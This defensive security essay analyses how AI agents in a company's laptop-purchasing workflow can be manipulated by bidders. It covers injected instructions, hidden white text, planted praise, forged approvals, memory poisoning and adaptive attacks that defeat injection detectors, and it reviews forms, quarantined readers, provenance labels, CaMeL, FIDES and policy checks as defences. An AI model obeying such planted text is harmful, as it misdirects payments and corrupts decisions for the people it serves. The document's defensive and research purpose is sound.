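Shopping experiments are closer to the laptop purchase, but they test only the agent that reads the sellers' text, not the later stages. In Microsoft's simulated market, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), restaurants and contractors could advertise with invented awards, invented customer numbers and injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Injections often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business, while invented awards and customer numbers also worked on two small open models. Every model favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges also changed what agents bought.

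In *AgentLAB*, a newer test, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told shopping agents to favour low prices and planted text about quality or brands in search results and product pages. The attack succeeded in 79.2% of tasks with GPT-4o and 73.7% with GPT-5.1, but only 15.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one task, an agent had to buy a T-shirt for less than $70. It paid $13.71 without the attack and $49.99 with it. Both prices were under the limit, so a budget check would not have revealed the attack.

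Some of the planted text resembled an ordinary injection, since it claimed to clarify the user's wishes or tried to override the instruction about price. A program that detects malicious instructions cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 7.8%, so much of the effect probably came from text that looked like an instruction. The same program might do little against plain praise.

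#### The price of a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, tested plain praise. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and raised that product's price step by step. If *S*(*g*) is the share of runs in which the model still chooses it at a premium of *g*, the sentence is worth

the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½.

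When GPT-4o chose between headphones, a recommendation by audio experts was worth 19.8% of the price, a claim to be the best-selling model with more than 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, and a neutral factual sentence was worth about 2%. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the added sentence, whether that was the customer claim or the neutral one, so counting how often it chose each product would have made the two sentences look equally strong.

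For Claude Sonnet, the expert recommendation offset a price difference of only 1.6%. But this measure combines the sentence's effect with the model's sensitivity to price, so it doesn't rank models by how easily praise affects them. If the comparison stage reacted to the customer claim as GPT-4o did, the claim could offset a price difference of about 6,200 euros on the 48,000-euro order, though nobody has measured this for business purchases.

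True information can also mislead a model if it comes late. In one test in *CAVEAT* (2026), search results gave the price of a product's basic version, and the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra, in its low setting, made a poor choice in 35 of 60 runs. A bidder could mislead a model in the same way by stating the delivery charge only in an attachment.

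### Signs in the records of one purchase

An auditor can look for some signs of bias without running anything again.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The winner is not the bidder that the scoring rules would select from the forms | Forms, scores and purchasing rules | The rules leave room for judgment |
| Bidders with similar facts received different grades | Supplier file and earlier purchases | The company changed its criteria |
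| The wording of a reason is much warmer or harsher than its facts | Notes and explanations | The model usually writes that way |
| A stored note vouches for a company without giving evidence | Supplier file and assistants' memories | An employee wrote it |
| The bid that the model read first usually wins | Logs of past comparisons | The company sorts bids by price |

The scoring-rule check would have caught the expensive T-shirt, because the cheaper one was also in the agent's search results, but it would not catch the wrong risk grade, which is an input to the scores. The tone of a reason is the weakest sign, because Hsu and colleagues found that it changed on average across many cases but did not test whether it could identify a single biased judgment.

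An assistant's stored notes can reveal an instruction that is no longer visible. Most of the instructions that Microsoft (2026) found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons were to remember a company as a trusted or authoritative source. Microsoft recommends searching links for such words and deleting memories that the user doesn't recognise. It did not measure how many later recommendations the planted text changed.

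### Running the purchase again without the source

The records of one purchase can't show how the supplier check would have turned out without the website. *AgentSentry* (2026), a proposed defence for agents, addresses a similar problem, since inspecting the text is not enough to tell whether an action followed from the user's request or from planted text. It restores the agent's saved state and reruns the step, changing only the outside content. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes one passage at a time to measure how much each affects the model's next action.

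An auditor can use this method on the supplier check. Let *D* be all the documents it read and *d* the bidder's website. The website's influence is

*I*(*d*) = average grade with *D* − average grade with *D* without *d*.

The auditor needs several runs of each kind because a model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the bidder gets a low-risk grade in 14 of 20 runs with the website and in 8 of 20 without it. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15, so it could just about be due to chance. With 50 runs of each kind, the standard error falls to about 10 points. The auditor should then pass both versions of the grade and the note to the comparison stage to see whether the difference changes the ranking.

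A difference in the grade shows that the website affected it, but not that the website was manipulative. The website may have contained a genuine certificate that the company wanted the model to consider. The auditor can test this by replacing the website with a neutral version that keeps the checkable facts and leaves out the praise. If the grade falls with the neutral version too, the praise probably raised it. The auditor should vary the order of the bids in the same way for every version, because a bias towards the first bid could otherwise look like an effect of the text.

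An auditor who removes only one source can also miss an influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses the same method with four repeat answers for each omission, and counts a source as having no influence if that source only supports an answer the model would have given anyway. If a bidder makes the same claim on its website, in its offer and in an email, removing any one of them may change nothing. The auditor should therefore also run the model without anything the bidder wrote except the values needed to compare the offers.

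Wu and colleagues provide another reason to test a bidder's texts together. In a larger workflow with Gemini 3, they biased three agents one at a time and got shifts of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008. When they biased all three at once, the shift was 0.366, almost twice the sum. The combined effect also exceeded the sum for GPT-5.4, but it was smaller than the sum for the other three models. Single tests can therefore underestimate or overestimate the combined effect.

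The second run must also omit anything that earlier stages derived from the source. If the supplier check has already copied the website's praise into the supplier file, a run that leaves out only the website will still include that praise, and the two runs may agree for that reason alone.

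## Restricting what one stage may pass to the next

An auditor can rerun a purchase without a suspicious website to learn what the website did, but by then the order may already have gone out. To prevent the damage, a company can try to detect harmful text and keep it away from its models, for example by scanning bids for hidden commands. It can also assume that some harmful text will get through and limit what any text can do, for example by using a form that accepts only a number as the price for every bid, honest or not.

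### What detectors can't know

Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts that are not in the text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails, including one pair about a supplier agreement that was ready for signature. The emails in each pair differed by a single clause, which either claimed that company policy had already authorised the email assistant to reply or just mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The company's policy wasn't in the email, so no detector could have determined whether the claim was true.

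Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a general argument. If a bid mentions that the purchasing manager has cleared it, the model sees the same text whether the claim is true or false, and it cannot check. It must therefore act on the claim with the same probability *p* in both cases. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*, so

P(attack succeeds) + P(false block) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

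A stricter model only exchanges one error for the other. The argument applies only where the two cases look the same, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify. If the company records clearances in its own system and the workflow looks them up there, it can tell the cases apart. The argument is a good reason to make important claims checkable, but it doesn't prove that every workflow is insecure.

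Detectors also miss attacks they might have caught. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, ten of them injection defences, using attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the input by origin | Above 95% |
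| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text for injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The benchmark's standard attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A vendor's test with a fixed list of attacks can therefore be almost useless for predicting what a determined bidder could do.

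The automated attacks on the detectors had access to the detector's confidence after each try, which a bidder would lack. But Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 people. On a selection of the tests, the participants together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

#### The case for filters and training

Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Those attacks may well include hidden commands that bidders copy from the internet. However, a filter can help only on the channels it inspects, as Wang's tests of misplaced filters showed.

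A better argument for training is that a form can prevent an instruction from reaching the next stage, but it can't ensure that the intake model enters the right warranty. A model that follows one injection in 500 will enter fewer false values than one that follows one in 20. Training and structural limits therefore address different failures, and a company needs both.

Training a model to resist injections can also make it worse at its job. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained this way. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. In another test, where the models had to report suspicious content in emails containing injections, the original flagged 89.8% and SecAlign 54.6%. These results cover one trained model and may not apply to newer ones,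 but they are a reason to test such a model on the company's own task before buying it.

### Replacing a summary with a form

In the laptop purchase, the intake model writes a short summary of each bid, and the summary can contain anything. Suppose the company replaces the summary with a form that has fixed fields. The intake model fills in the form, and an ordinary program rejects any entry that doesn't fit its field.

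| Field | What the program accepts | What a dishonest bidder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A whole number of euros up to 100,000 | Hide a delivery charge elsewhere in the bid |
| Delivery date | A date within the next 365 days | Promise a date it cannot meet |
| Certificate number | Exactly eight digits | Invent a number or copy another company's |
| Source pages | A page from 1 to 40 for each value above | Put the false value on that page |

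The hidden sentence can no longer reach the comparison model, because no field has room for it. A forged message from the purchasing manager or a paragraph of praise would be blocked for the same reason. The other entries on the intake form, such as the warranty in years, can be restricted in the same way.

The amount of information a field can carry is the logarithm of the number of values it allows:

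capacity in bits = log₂(number of allowed values).

The price can carry 16.6 bits, the date 8.5, the certificate number 26.6 and the three page numbers 16 in total. Together that is about 68 bits, the same as ten characters of free text drawn from a set of 100 characters. A 500-character comment field can carry about 3,300 bits, more than enough for an instruction.

The program has to enforce the form's format, because a model that has followed an injection may also ignore a request to write only digits. The program can do this while the model writes, by blocking every token that would break the format (constrained decoding). It can also check the finished form.

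Some legitimate bids won't fit the form. A bidder may offer to deliver half the laptops in March and the rest in May, when the form has space for only one date. If the program rejects the bid, this is a false block, meaning that the workflow has refused a legitimate request. Adding a comment field would make room for the second date, but it would also reopen the route for injected instructions that the form closed. The company could instead add a second date field, or send comments only to an employee and never to a later model. Fields for product and company names need the same care, because a field that accepts any text can carry injected instructions just as a comment field can.

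#### False values and steered choices

The form doesn't stop a false value, because a three-year warranty is a valid entry whether or not it is true. The source page makes such an entry easier to check, because an employee or a program can compare the two. The comparison should use the page as a person sees it, because a program that searches the extracted text might find the bidder's white sentence and treat it as confirmation.

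A bidder can also steer a choice within the allowed options. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted document may sometimes be safe to act on, because the document's influence is then limited to one bit. Its example is an assistant that checks whether an email contains a meeting request, where the worst result of a wrong answer is an unwanted calendar entry or a missed meeting. Allowing fewer bits in a field makes it harder to send an instruction through it, but does not limit how much money depends on it. In the laptop purchase, one bit is enough to approve an order for 48,000 euros.

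A risk grade raised by praise also fits the form, so the form would not block it, although leaving out the written reason removed most of this kind of shift in the recall study.

### A reader without tools

A quarantined reader is a model that reads outside text but has no tools and can return only values in a fixed format. Like the form, it limits what intake passes on, but it also limits what the model can do while it reads. A second model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees the outside text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) traces this design to a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison. The paper's general principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

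Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give an example close to purchasing, in which an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If one model both reads the files and sends the email, a malicious file can contain instructions to send other documents to the attacker. In the safer version, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then do no more than pass as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by sending a real one. The researchers call this the map-reduce pattern, after a method for splitting up large computations.

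The laptop workflow could use a separate reader for each bid. A program could then reject bids that miss a mandatory requirement and sort the rest by price. If a model has to weigh the bids, it should receive only the checked forms.

The planning model can also use a value without seeing it. The reader stores a delivery address under a name such as ADDRESS_1, the planning model writes an order containing that name, and ordinary software fills in the address when the order goes out. Text hidden in the address can't influence the planning model, but a wrong address would still go on the order.

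A quarantined reader can also leak secrets if it receives more than the document it has to read. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection makes a reader with access to private notes quote them in a reply, which the plan then sends. A reader that answers a bidder's email should therefore not have other bidders' prices in its context.

### Fixing the plan before reading

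If the model settles its list of actions before it reads any outside text, an injection cannot add to the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that plans two steps, reading the user's calendar and emailing today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the content of the email, but it can't make the assistant send a second one to someone else. In Wang's canary tests, a fixed plan would also have had no step for sending the extra report to the attacker.

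Dividing a purchase into five stages fixes much of the plan in advance, but an agent within a stage may still choose its own actions. For instance, the agent that checks suppliers may decide which pages to open and what to write in the supplier file. The designer can fix these steps too, for example by allowing only one entry per bidder, in a set format.

Some purchasing workflows need to respond to what the bids contain, for example by requesting a missing certificate. The plan can include a branch for this, in which the reader reports whether the certificate is there and the workflow sends a standard letter if it isn't. The bidder can determine which branch the workflow takes but can't add a new one.

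This works only if the designer anticipated the situation. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks where an agent has to decide what to do based on what it finds along the way. None protected the agent reliably while letting it work usefully and quickly. Some of those that controlled the agent's actions refused too early to be useful for complex tasks, and the cost rose to as much as three times that of an unprotected agent. Many defences had looked good in earlier tests because the user's request already contained everything the agent needed. A purchasing workflow can't rely on the request alone, because it has to use what the bidders wrote.

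### Labels that survive a summary

The comparison model may receive a risk grade with no indication that it came from a bidder's own website. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) calls this problem trust inheritance, meaning that a later stage accepts an earlier stage's output without checking it. He recommends treating any transformed text as untrusted until it is explicitly reclassified. He has not yet tested the defence he proposes.

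The remedy is to record provenance, meaning which source and which stage a value came from, and to keep this record attached to the value. When a program copies a price, it can copy the label as well. Summaries are harder, because nobody can reliably tell which sentence of a model's output came from which document. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the labels of everything the model read. If W(*x*) is the set of people who could have influenced *x*, and a model produces *z* from *x* and *y*, then

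W(*z*) = W(*x*) ∪ W(*y*).

A summary of a trusted company record and an untrusted website is untrusted, however neutral it sounds. The program must store the "untrusted" label separately from the summary, because a model could drop a label written into the text and an injected instruction could add a false one.

This rule is safe, but it soon makes the labels useless. The comparison model reads all three forms, the grades and the product reviews, so its output carries the labels of all three bidders and every reviewer, and the approval inherits them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as label explosion, where every piece of data ends up labelled as coming from every source. Its proposed remedies include estimating how much each source contributed and accepting signed documents as grounds for a narrower label. The second could work for a certificate signed by the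 body that issued it.

In the laptop purchase, the simplest remedy is to keep important values out of the models. A program can copy the bank account directly from the chosen bidder's form to the order, so the account's label lists only that bidder. If each stage's model rewrites the order details instead, the label will list every bidder and reviewer.

A label that records who supplied a file doesn't depend on what the file contains, but a label can also come from a filter that judges the content. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) describes a system that keeps a shared record of provenance across several agents but uses a classifier to judge how far to trust each piece of text. The paper reports that the system detected 94% of injections and reduced the influence of untrusted content from 0.24 to 0.07 on the paper's own measure. A bidder who fools the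 classifier gets a good label, so the adaptive attacks on detectors are a threat here too.

### Biba's integrity rule

Labels prevent damage only if some rule uses them. Kenneth Biba set out the classic rule in 1977, long before language models, to keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data in a computer system. Let L(*x*) be the trust level of a program or a piece of data, with higher numbers for greater trust. In the strict version, a program *s*

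- may read data *d* only if L(*d*) ≥ L(*s*);
- may write to data *d* only if L(*d*) ≤ L(*s*).

A trusted program therefore cannot take in bad data, and an untrusted program cannot alter good data. Biba also described a more flexible version, in which a program may read anything but its own level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read:

new L(*s*) = min(L(*s*), L(*d*)).

The supplier check could work under the flexible version. It would start at a high level and read the company's supplier file, then drop to the bidders' level when it opened their websites. After that, it could no longer write to the supplier file, so it could not leave a false note there that would affect the purchase of monitors six months later. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that read outside text. Once an agent has read something untrusted, it can still use tools, but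 the rules restrict its calls.

Neither version would let the company buy a laptop. The strict version would stop the order stage from reading a form that contains a bidder's price, and the flexible one would remove the stage's right to pay once it had read the form. A usable system needs exceptions that raise the trust level of particular values after a check, a step computer scientists call endorsement. Much of the security then depends on which values get an exception and who or what checks them.

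### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, enforce rules of this kind on AI agents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind developed. In CaMeL, one model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a short computer program. An interpreter runs the plan and calls a quarantined reader when it needs something from a document. The interpreter stores each answer with a record of its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, a policy check written in ordinary code applies fixed rules to these records and allows or refuses the call.

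Under such a system, the plan for the laptop payment might extract the price and bank account from each bid, select the winner and pay. The check at the last step would block the payment because the account number came from the bidder. An injection could make the reader return a different account number, but it couldn't change the label showing that the number came from the bidder.

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, also hides untrusted text from the planning model, but the model can choose to read it. If the model reads it, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy check blocks consequential actions. This is close to Biba's flexible rule.

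#### Security and lost work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The completion rates below are averages of the four areas' results when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
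| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

FIDES with policy checks stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. The completion rate fell especially far in banking, from 98.8% to 52.5%. Many banking tasks, such as paying an invoice, required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is supposed to prevent. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger model, which raised its completion rate in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

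The zero in the table depends on three choices that matter for a purchasing department. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come from a field they had wrongly trusted. A company doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use and must rely on its own map of the workflow. Costa and colleagues also removed some attacks that the benchmark had counted as successful, including ones that changed the agent's text but not its actions, although in a purchase the changed text can be a false warranty. Finally, the version they tested did not force the reader's answers into a fixed format, so the results don't measure how well forms work.

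The FIDES evaluation used a single known type of attack and did not adapt it to FIDES. This matters less than it would for a detector, because the policy check uses labels, not wording. But a better attack could still make the reader return more wrong values.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in completed tasks on AgentDojo at up to 30% for this type of defence, which includes CaMeL and FIDES. The GPT-4o results for FIDES show a larger loss, so the 30% may refer to stronger models. Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual comparison, because the protected agent has to finish without help while the unprotected one takes risky actions that a careful company would have a person approve. A fairer test would count how many approvals each agent needs.

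#### A gap in the labels

Labels that follow values can fail to show that untrusted data influenced which action the workflow took. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that takes one of two branches depending on the reader's answer. An attacker who controls the answer controls the branch, and in the paper's example uses it to learn a secret, although none of the values in the later tool calls has an untrusted label. The same could happen in a purchase. If the reader answers that a certificate is present, the workflow skips the letter asking for it and goes on to approval, and no label shows that the bidder caused this. The designer can fix this by giving every action in a branch the label of the answer that led to it, but the workflow will then block more legitimate actions.

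#### Successors in 2026

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so it may block a forbidden payment only after the workflow has done all the other work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a form of Python whose behaviour is hard to analyse in advance. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the plan into a simplified model of every path it could take and checks these paths before the plan runs. It can check rules about order, such as requiring approval before payment. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and can try to repair the plan. Because the translation simplifies the plan, CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans that contain loops.

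One of its example rules forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. In the laptop purchase, this rule would block every legitimate payment too, because the price always comes from the bidder. The company could require the bank account to come from its own records, but it would have to endorse the price.

PRUDENTIA, the system that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, includes such endorsements in its planning. Its planning model is given the rules and can request a person's approval for a single action or their endorsement of a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and it reduced requests to a person by a factor of up to 1.9. These counts come from runs without attacks and assume the person always agrees.

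If an employee who can't see the white text endorses the whole laptop bid, the hidden sentence becomes trusted along with the price, and the planning model may then read it with its full permissions. Endorsing only the price on the form leaves the hidden sentence untrusted.

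## Checking authority outside the models before an order or payment

Limits on handoffs can keep a bidder's hidden sentence from reaching the order stage, but they still let an approval through, even if it rests on a false warranty. A company can add a last check in ordinary software that compares the order with the company's own records and rules. This software can't assess whether the laptops are a good choice, but no wording in a bid can make it authorize a payment.

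### Why the word "approved" is not an approval

A manager's signature on a purchase request counts because the company gave her the right to approve it and colleagues can check that she signed. The word "approved" in a model's input doesn't show who wrote it or whether they had that right. It may come from the approval stage, a summary of an email or the bid itself, and it looks the same in each case. A name, date or reference number doesn't help, since a bidder can write those too.

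The company should store approvals where neither models nor outsiders can add or change them, and have the payment software look them up by purchase number. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, divides the work similarly. The company's application installs the rules, classifies the sources and issues approvals. The agent may propose an action but may not change the rules or issue an approval.

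This separation must also hold in the running system. *Agenra* enforces it inside a Python program, but according to its threat model, this does not restrain arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run its own code in the same program might bypass the rules, so running the payment check on a separate system is safer.

### How a policy check works

With a policy check in place, the order model in the laptop purchase would write a request naming the supplier, the amount and the account, instead of operating the payment system itself. The policy check would look up the facts, apply the rules, and either carry out the request or refuse it. The order model must have no other way to pay, and the check must get its facts from the company's records, not from the intake form.

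A payment request can be wrong even if each part of it passes a separate check. If the approval is for one bidder but the account number belongs to another genuine supplier, a program that checks the two separately will find a real approval and a known account, then pay the wrong company. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a gate that prevents this. It requires authority for the values in the protected fields, for the exact effect and for making the call at all, and all three must refer to the same action. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, no forbidden action got past the gate, and the agent completed the task safely in 231. The other 169 may include ordinary failures by the agent as well as refusals.

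### Signed single-use tokens

If an approval has to pass through other software on its way to the payment system, a signature can protect it. The approval software writes a short signed record called a token, which has nothing to do with the tokens of text that a language model predicts. Let *m* be the contents of the record: the purchase number, supplier, amount, bank account, expiry time and a random number. Using a secret key *k*, the software calculates

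*t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*),

where HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can feasibly work out without the key. The payment software holds the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. If someone has changed 48,000 to 84,000 or replaced the account number, the results differ and the software refuses to pay.

The payment software records each random number it accepts and refuses any repeat, so no one can use a token twice. But a payment may fail after the software has accepted its token, perhaps because the connection to the bank broke. *Agenra* counts an attempt against the agent's quota even if its outcome is unknown. It makes sense to count a payment token as used in the same situation, because an automatic retry could pay the supplier twice. An employee can check with the bank before anyone issues a new token.

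A valid signature shows only that whoever made the token had the key. If the approval software signs whatever its model approves, a bidder who misleads the model gets a genuine signature without stealing the key.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each stage only the permissions its task requires. The order stage needs to pay one supplier one amount, so the company could give it a short-lived credential that allows only that payment. Such a credential works much like the capability Hardy proposed for his compiler.

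In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), uses a procurement agent to show the risk of excessive permissions. In its example, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, which lets them change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's own identity.

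This example is invented. The guidance calls it "the incident", which could mislead someone who reads only that passage, but the heading is "Scenario example" and the text names no company. The example shows how such an attack could work but is not evidence of how often one happens.

The agencies recommend checking an agent's authority at every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that the system granted at startup and never checked again. They also recommend that the people who design or operate the system, not the AI, decide when an action needs human approval. The laptop workflow seems to comply, since the company set the 50,000-euro threshold, but the price on the intake form still determines whether the threshold applies.

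### A test with forged approvals

Safin and colleagues tested a policy check and signed tokens in a chain of four agents. A Supervisor, an ordinary program, passed each task to a Researcher that retrieved documents, a Validator that approved or rejected the task, and an Executor that carried it out. The Researcher and Validator used the same model, Gemma 4. The 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, acted on a database of 1,000 email records from the energy company Enron. The researchers ran each task with three random seeds, for 180 runs per condition.

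One attack replaced the Validator with a program that forged an approval for every task. In the other, the Validator worked normally, but the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval.

| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced Validator | None | 100% | 0% |
| Replaced Validator | Token and policy check | 0% | 0% |
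| Forged approval in a document | None | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | Token and policy check | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval in a document | Token, policy check and cleaning step | 0% | 7.4% |

#### The replaced Validator

With the checks on, the replaced Validator still approved every unsafe task, but the Executor carried out none of them. The study calls the attack memory poisoning and reports that it bypassed the Validator's judgment in 100% of cases, but the test's design guaranteed that figure because the replacement program never consulted a model to judge the tasks. The attack shows what happens after a bidder has completely taken over the approval stage, not how easily a bidder could do so.

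The 0% in the main test came from a policy check that used the same safe and unsafe labels the researchers used to score the results. The test showed that the Executor followed its policy, but not that the policy could identify unsafe tasks. Safin and colleagues repeated the test without the labels, using a handwritten list of which actions could affect which data, and again no unsafe task got through. The list matched the labels on all 60 tasks, but the same group wrote both the tasks and the list. A company that writes rules for purchases it hasn't seen yet should expect some mistakes.

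The attacker in these tests also held the signing key. Safin and colleagues tested the token and the policy check separately, with one seed and 60 runs per condition, to find out which was stopping the attacker. The token alone gave the same results as no protection, because the attacker could sign its own approvals. The policy check alone gave the same results as both checks together. They write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They did not test an attacker without the key, the case where a token should help most.

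#### Blocked legitimate tasks

The forged approval in a document caused no unsafe action even when both checks were off, because the Validator rejected every unsafe task. But it also rejected about half of the legitimate ones, apparently because the forgery was conspicuous and included a confidence score and a claim about its origin. The token and policy check couldn't correct this, because they can only stop actions that the Validator has approved. The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% is therefore probably due to variation in the Validator's answers. With only three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 28% to 70%.

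Safin and colleagues then added a cleaning step between the Researcher and the Validator. This step called the same model again, with instructions to remove any claim that someone had already approved the task. It removed the forged claim in 97.2% of the attacked runs, and false blocks fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. In a separate test on 60 clean documents, it removed nothing.

The cleaning step had a small drawback. With the suspicious claim removed, the Validator approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), though the policy check stopped all three. These three runs are better evidence for the policy check than the runs with the replaced Validator, because a working model made the mistake.

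A less obvious forgery might get past the cleaning step, and Safin and colleagues don't present that step as a security control. The false blocks are still a risk in purchasing. If handoffs carry free text, a competitor could plant a clumsy fake approval in a review of a rival's laptop, hoping the approval model rejects the purchase.

### Controls that businesses already use

Companies had to guard against dishonest payments long before they used AI. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on the subject, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier research had concentrated on military secrecy and neglected the accuracy of business records. They proposed well-formed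 transactions, separation of duty and an audit trail.

In a well-formed transaction, people can change important records only through a program that keeps the records consistent, as in bookkeeping, where every entry needs a matching entry in another account. The program may also accept outside data if it checks the data and rejects whatever fails. This makes well-formed transactions more practical for purchasing than Biba's rule, which would block every laptop order.

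Separation of duty means that no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone. Clark and Wilson gave the example of a purchase in which one person authorises the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice, and another authorises the payment. Someone who could do all four could pay an invented company for goods that never arrived, and the books would still balance.

Dividing the laptop purchase into five stages protects the company less well than dividing duties among employees, who would have to conspire to defeat the control. Two stages can fail together just because they rely on the same intake form.

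*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which cites Clark and Wilson's work as a precursor to its design, gives stored data authority only if at least two independent sources support it. The sources must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate organisations. The company could apply the same rule to its supplier file.

#### Matching the order, delivery and invoice

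Before paying, many companies compare the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice. Suppose the 48,000 euros are for 40 laptops at 1,200 euros each. If only 38 arrive and the invoice charges for 40, the software holds the payment because the invoice is 2,400 euros too high. The delivery record should come from the person who unpacked the boxes, not from the supplier's shipping notice, because that notice also comes from outside the company.

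The laptop workflow can't do this yet, because it orders and pays in the same stage, before anything has arrived. The company would have to split the stage in two and pay after delivery. The software must also check that the order itself has a valid approval, which the agent handling the $45,000 invoice failed to do.

#### Confirming a new bank account

If a supplier asks for payment to a new account, an employee should call the supplier on a number the company already had. A number in the email or invoice can't confirm the request, because whoever wrote the false account number could have written the phone number too. This check would work against the invoice email that Barracuda found, even if the AI summary convinced an employee that the change was urgent.

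A new supplier is harder to verify because the company has no earlier phone number to call. The company could look for a number in an official business register, and some banks can confirm whether an account belongs to the named company. An employee should enter the account in the payment records only after these checks. The supplier check in the laptop workflow can write to the supplier file, so the company should keep bank details in a separate record that no model can change.

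### Rules for the laptop purchase

The company could write five rules for its policy check. The rules on the supplier, the token and the signatures apply before the order goes out, and all five apply before payment. Each token works only once, so the approval software issues one for the order and another for the payment.

Suppose that the policy check receives three payment requests.

- Changed account: an invoice email gives a new bank account and claims that the purchasing department has already approved the change.
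- Delivery charge: the intake model left out a charge of 3,000 euros, so the company approved 48,000 euros, but the invoice is for 51,000.
- False warranty: the bid with the white text won because intake recorded a three-year warranty instead of two. The price, account and delivery are all correct.

| Rule | Changed account | Delivery charge | False warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchasing department has cleared the supplier | Pass | Pass | Pass |
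| An unused token covers this supplier, amount and account | Refuse | Refuse | Pass |
| One employee has signed, or two if the total is above 50,000 euros | Pass | Refuse | Pass |
| The account is the one in the payment records | Refuse | Pass | Pass |
| The order, delivery record and invoice agree | Pass | Refuse | Pass |

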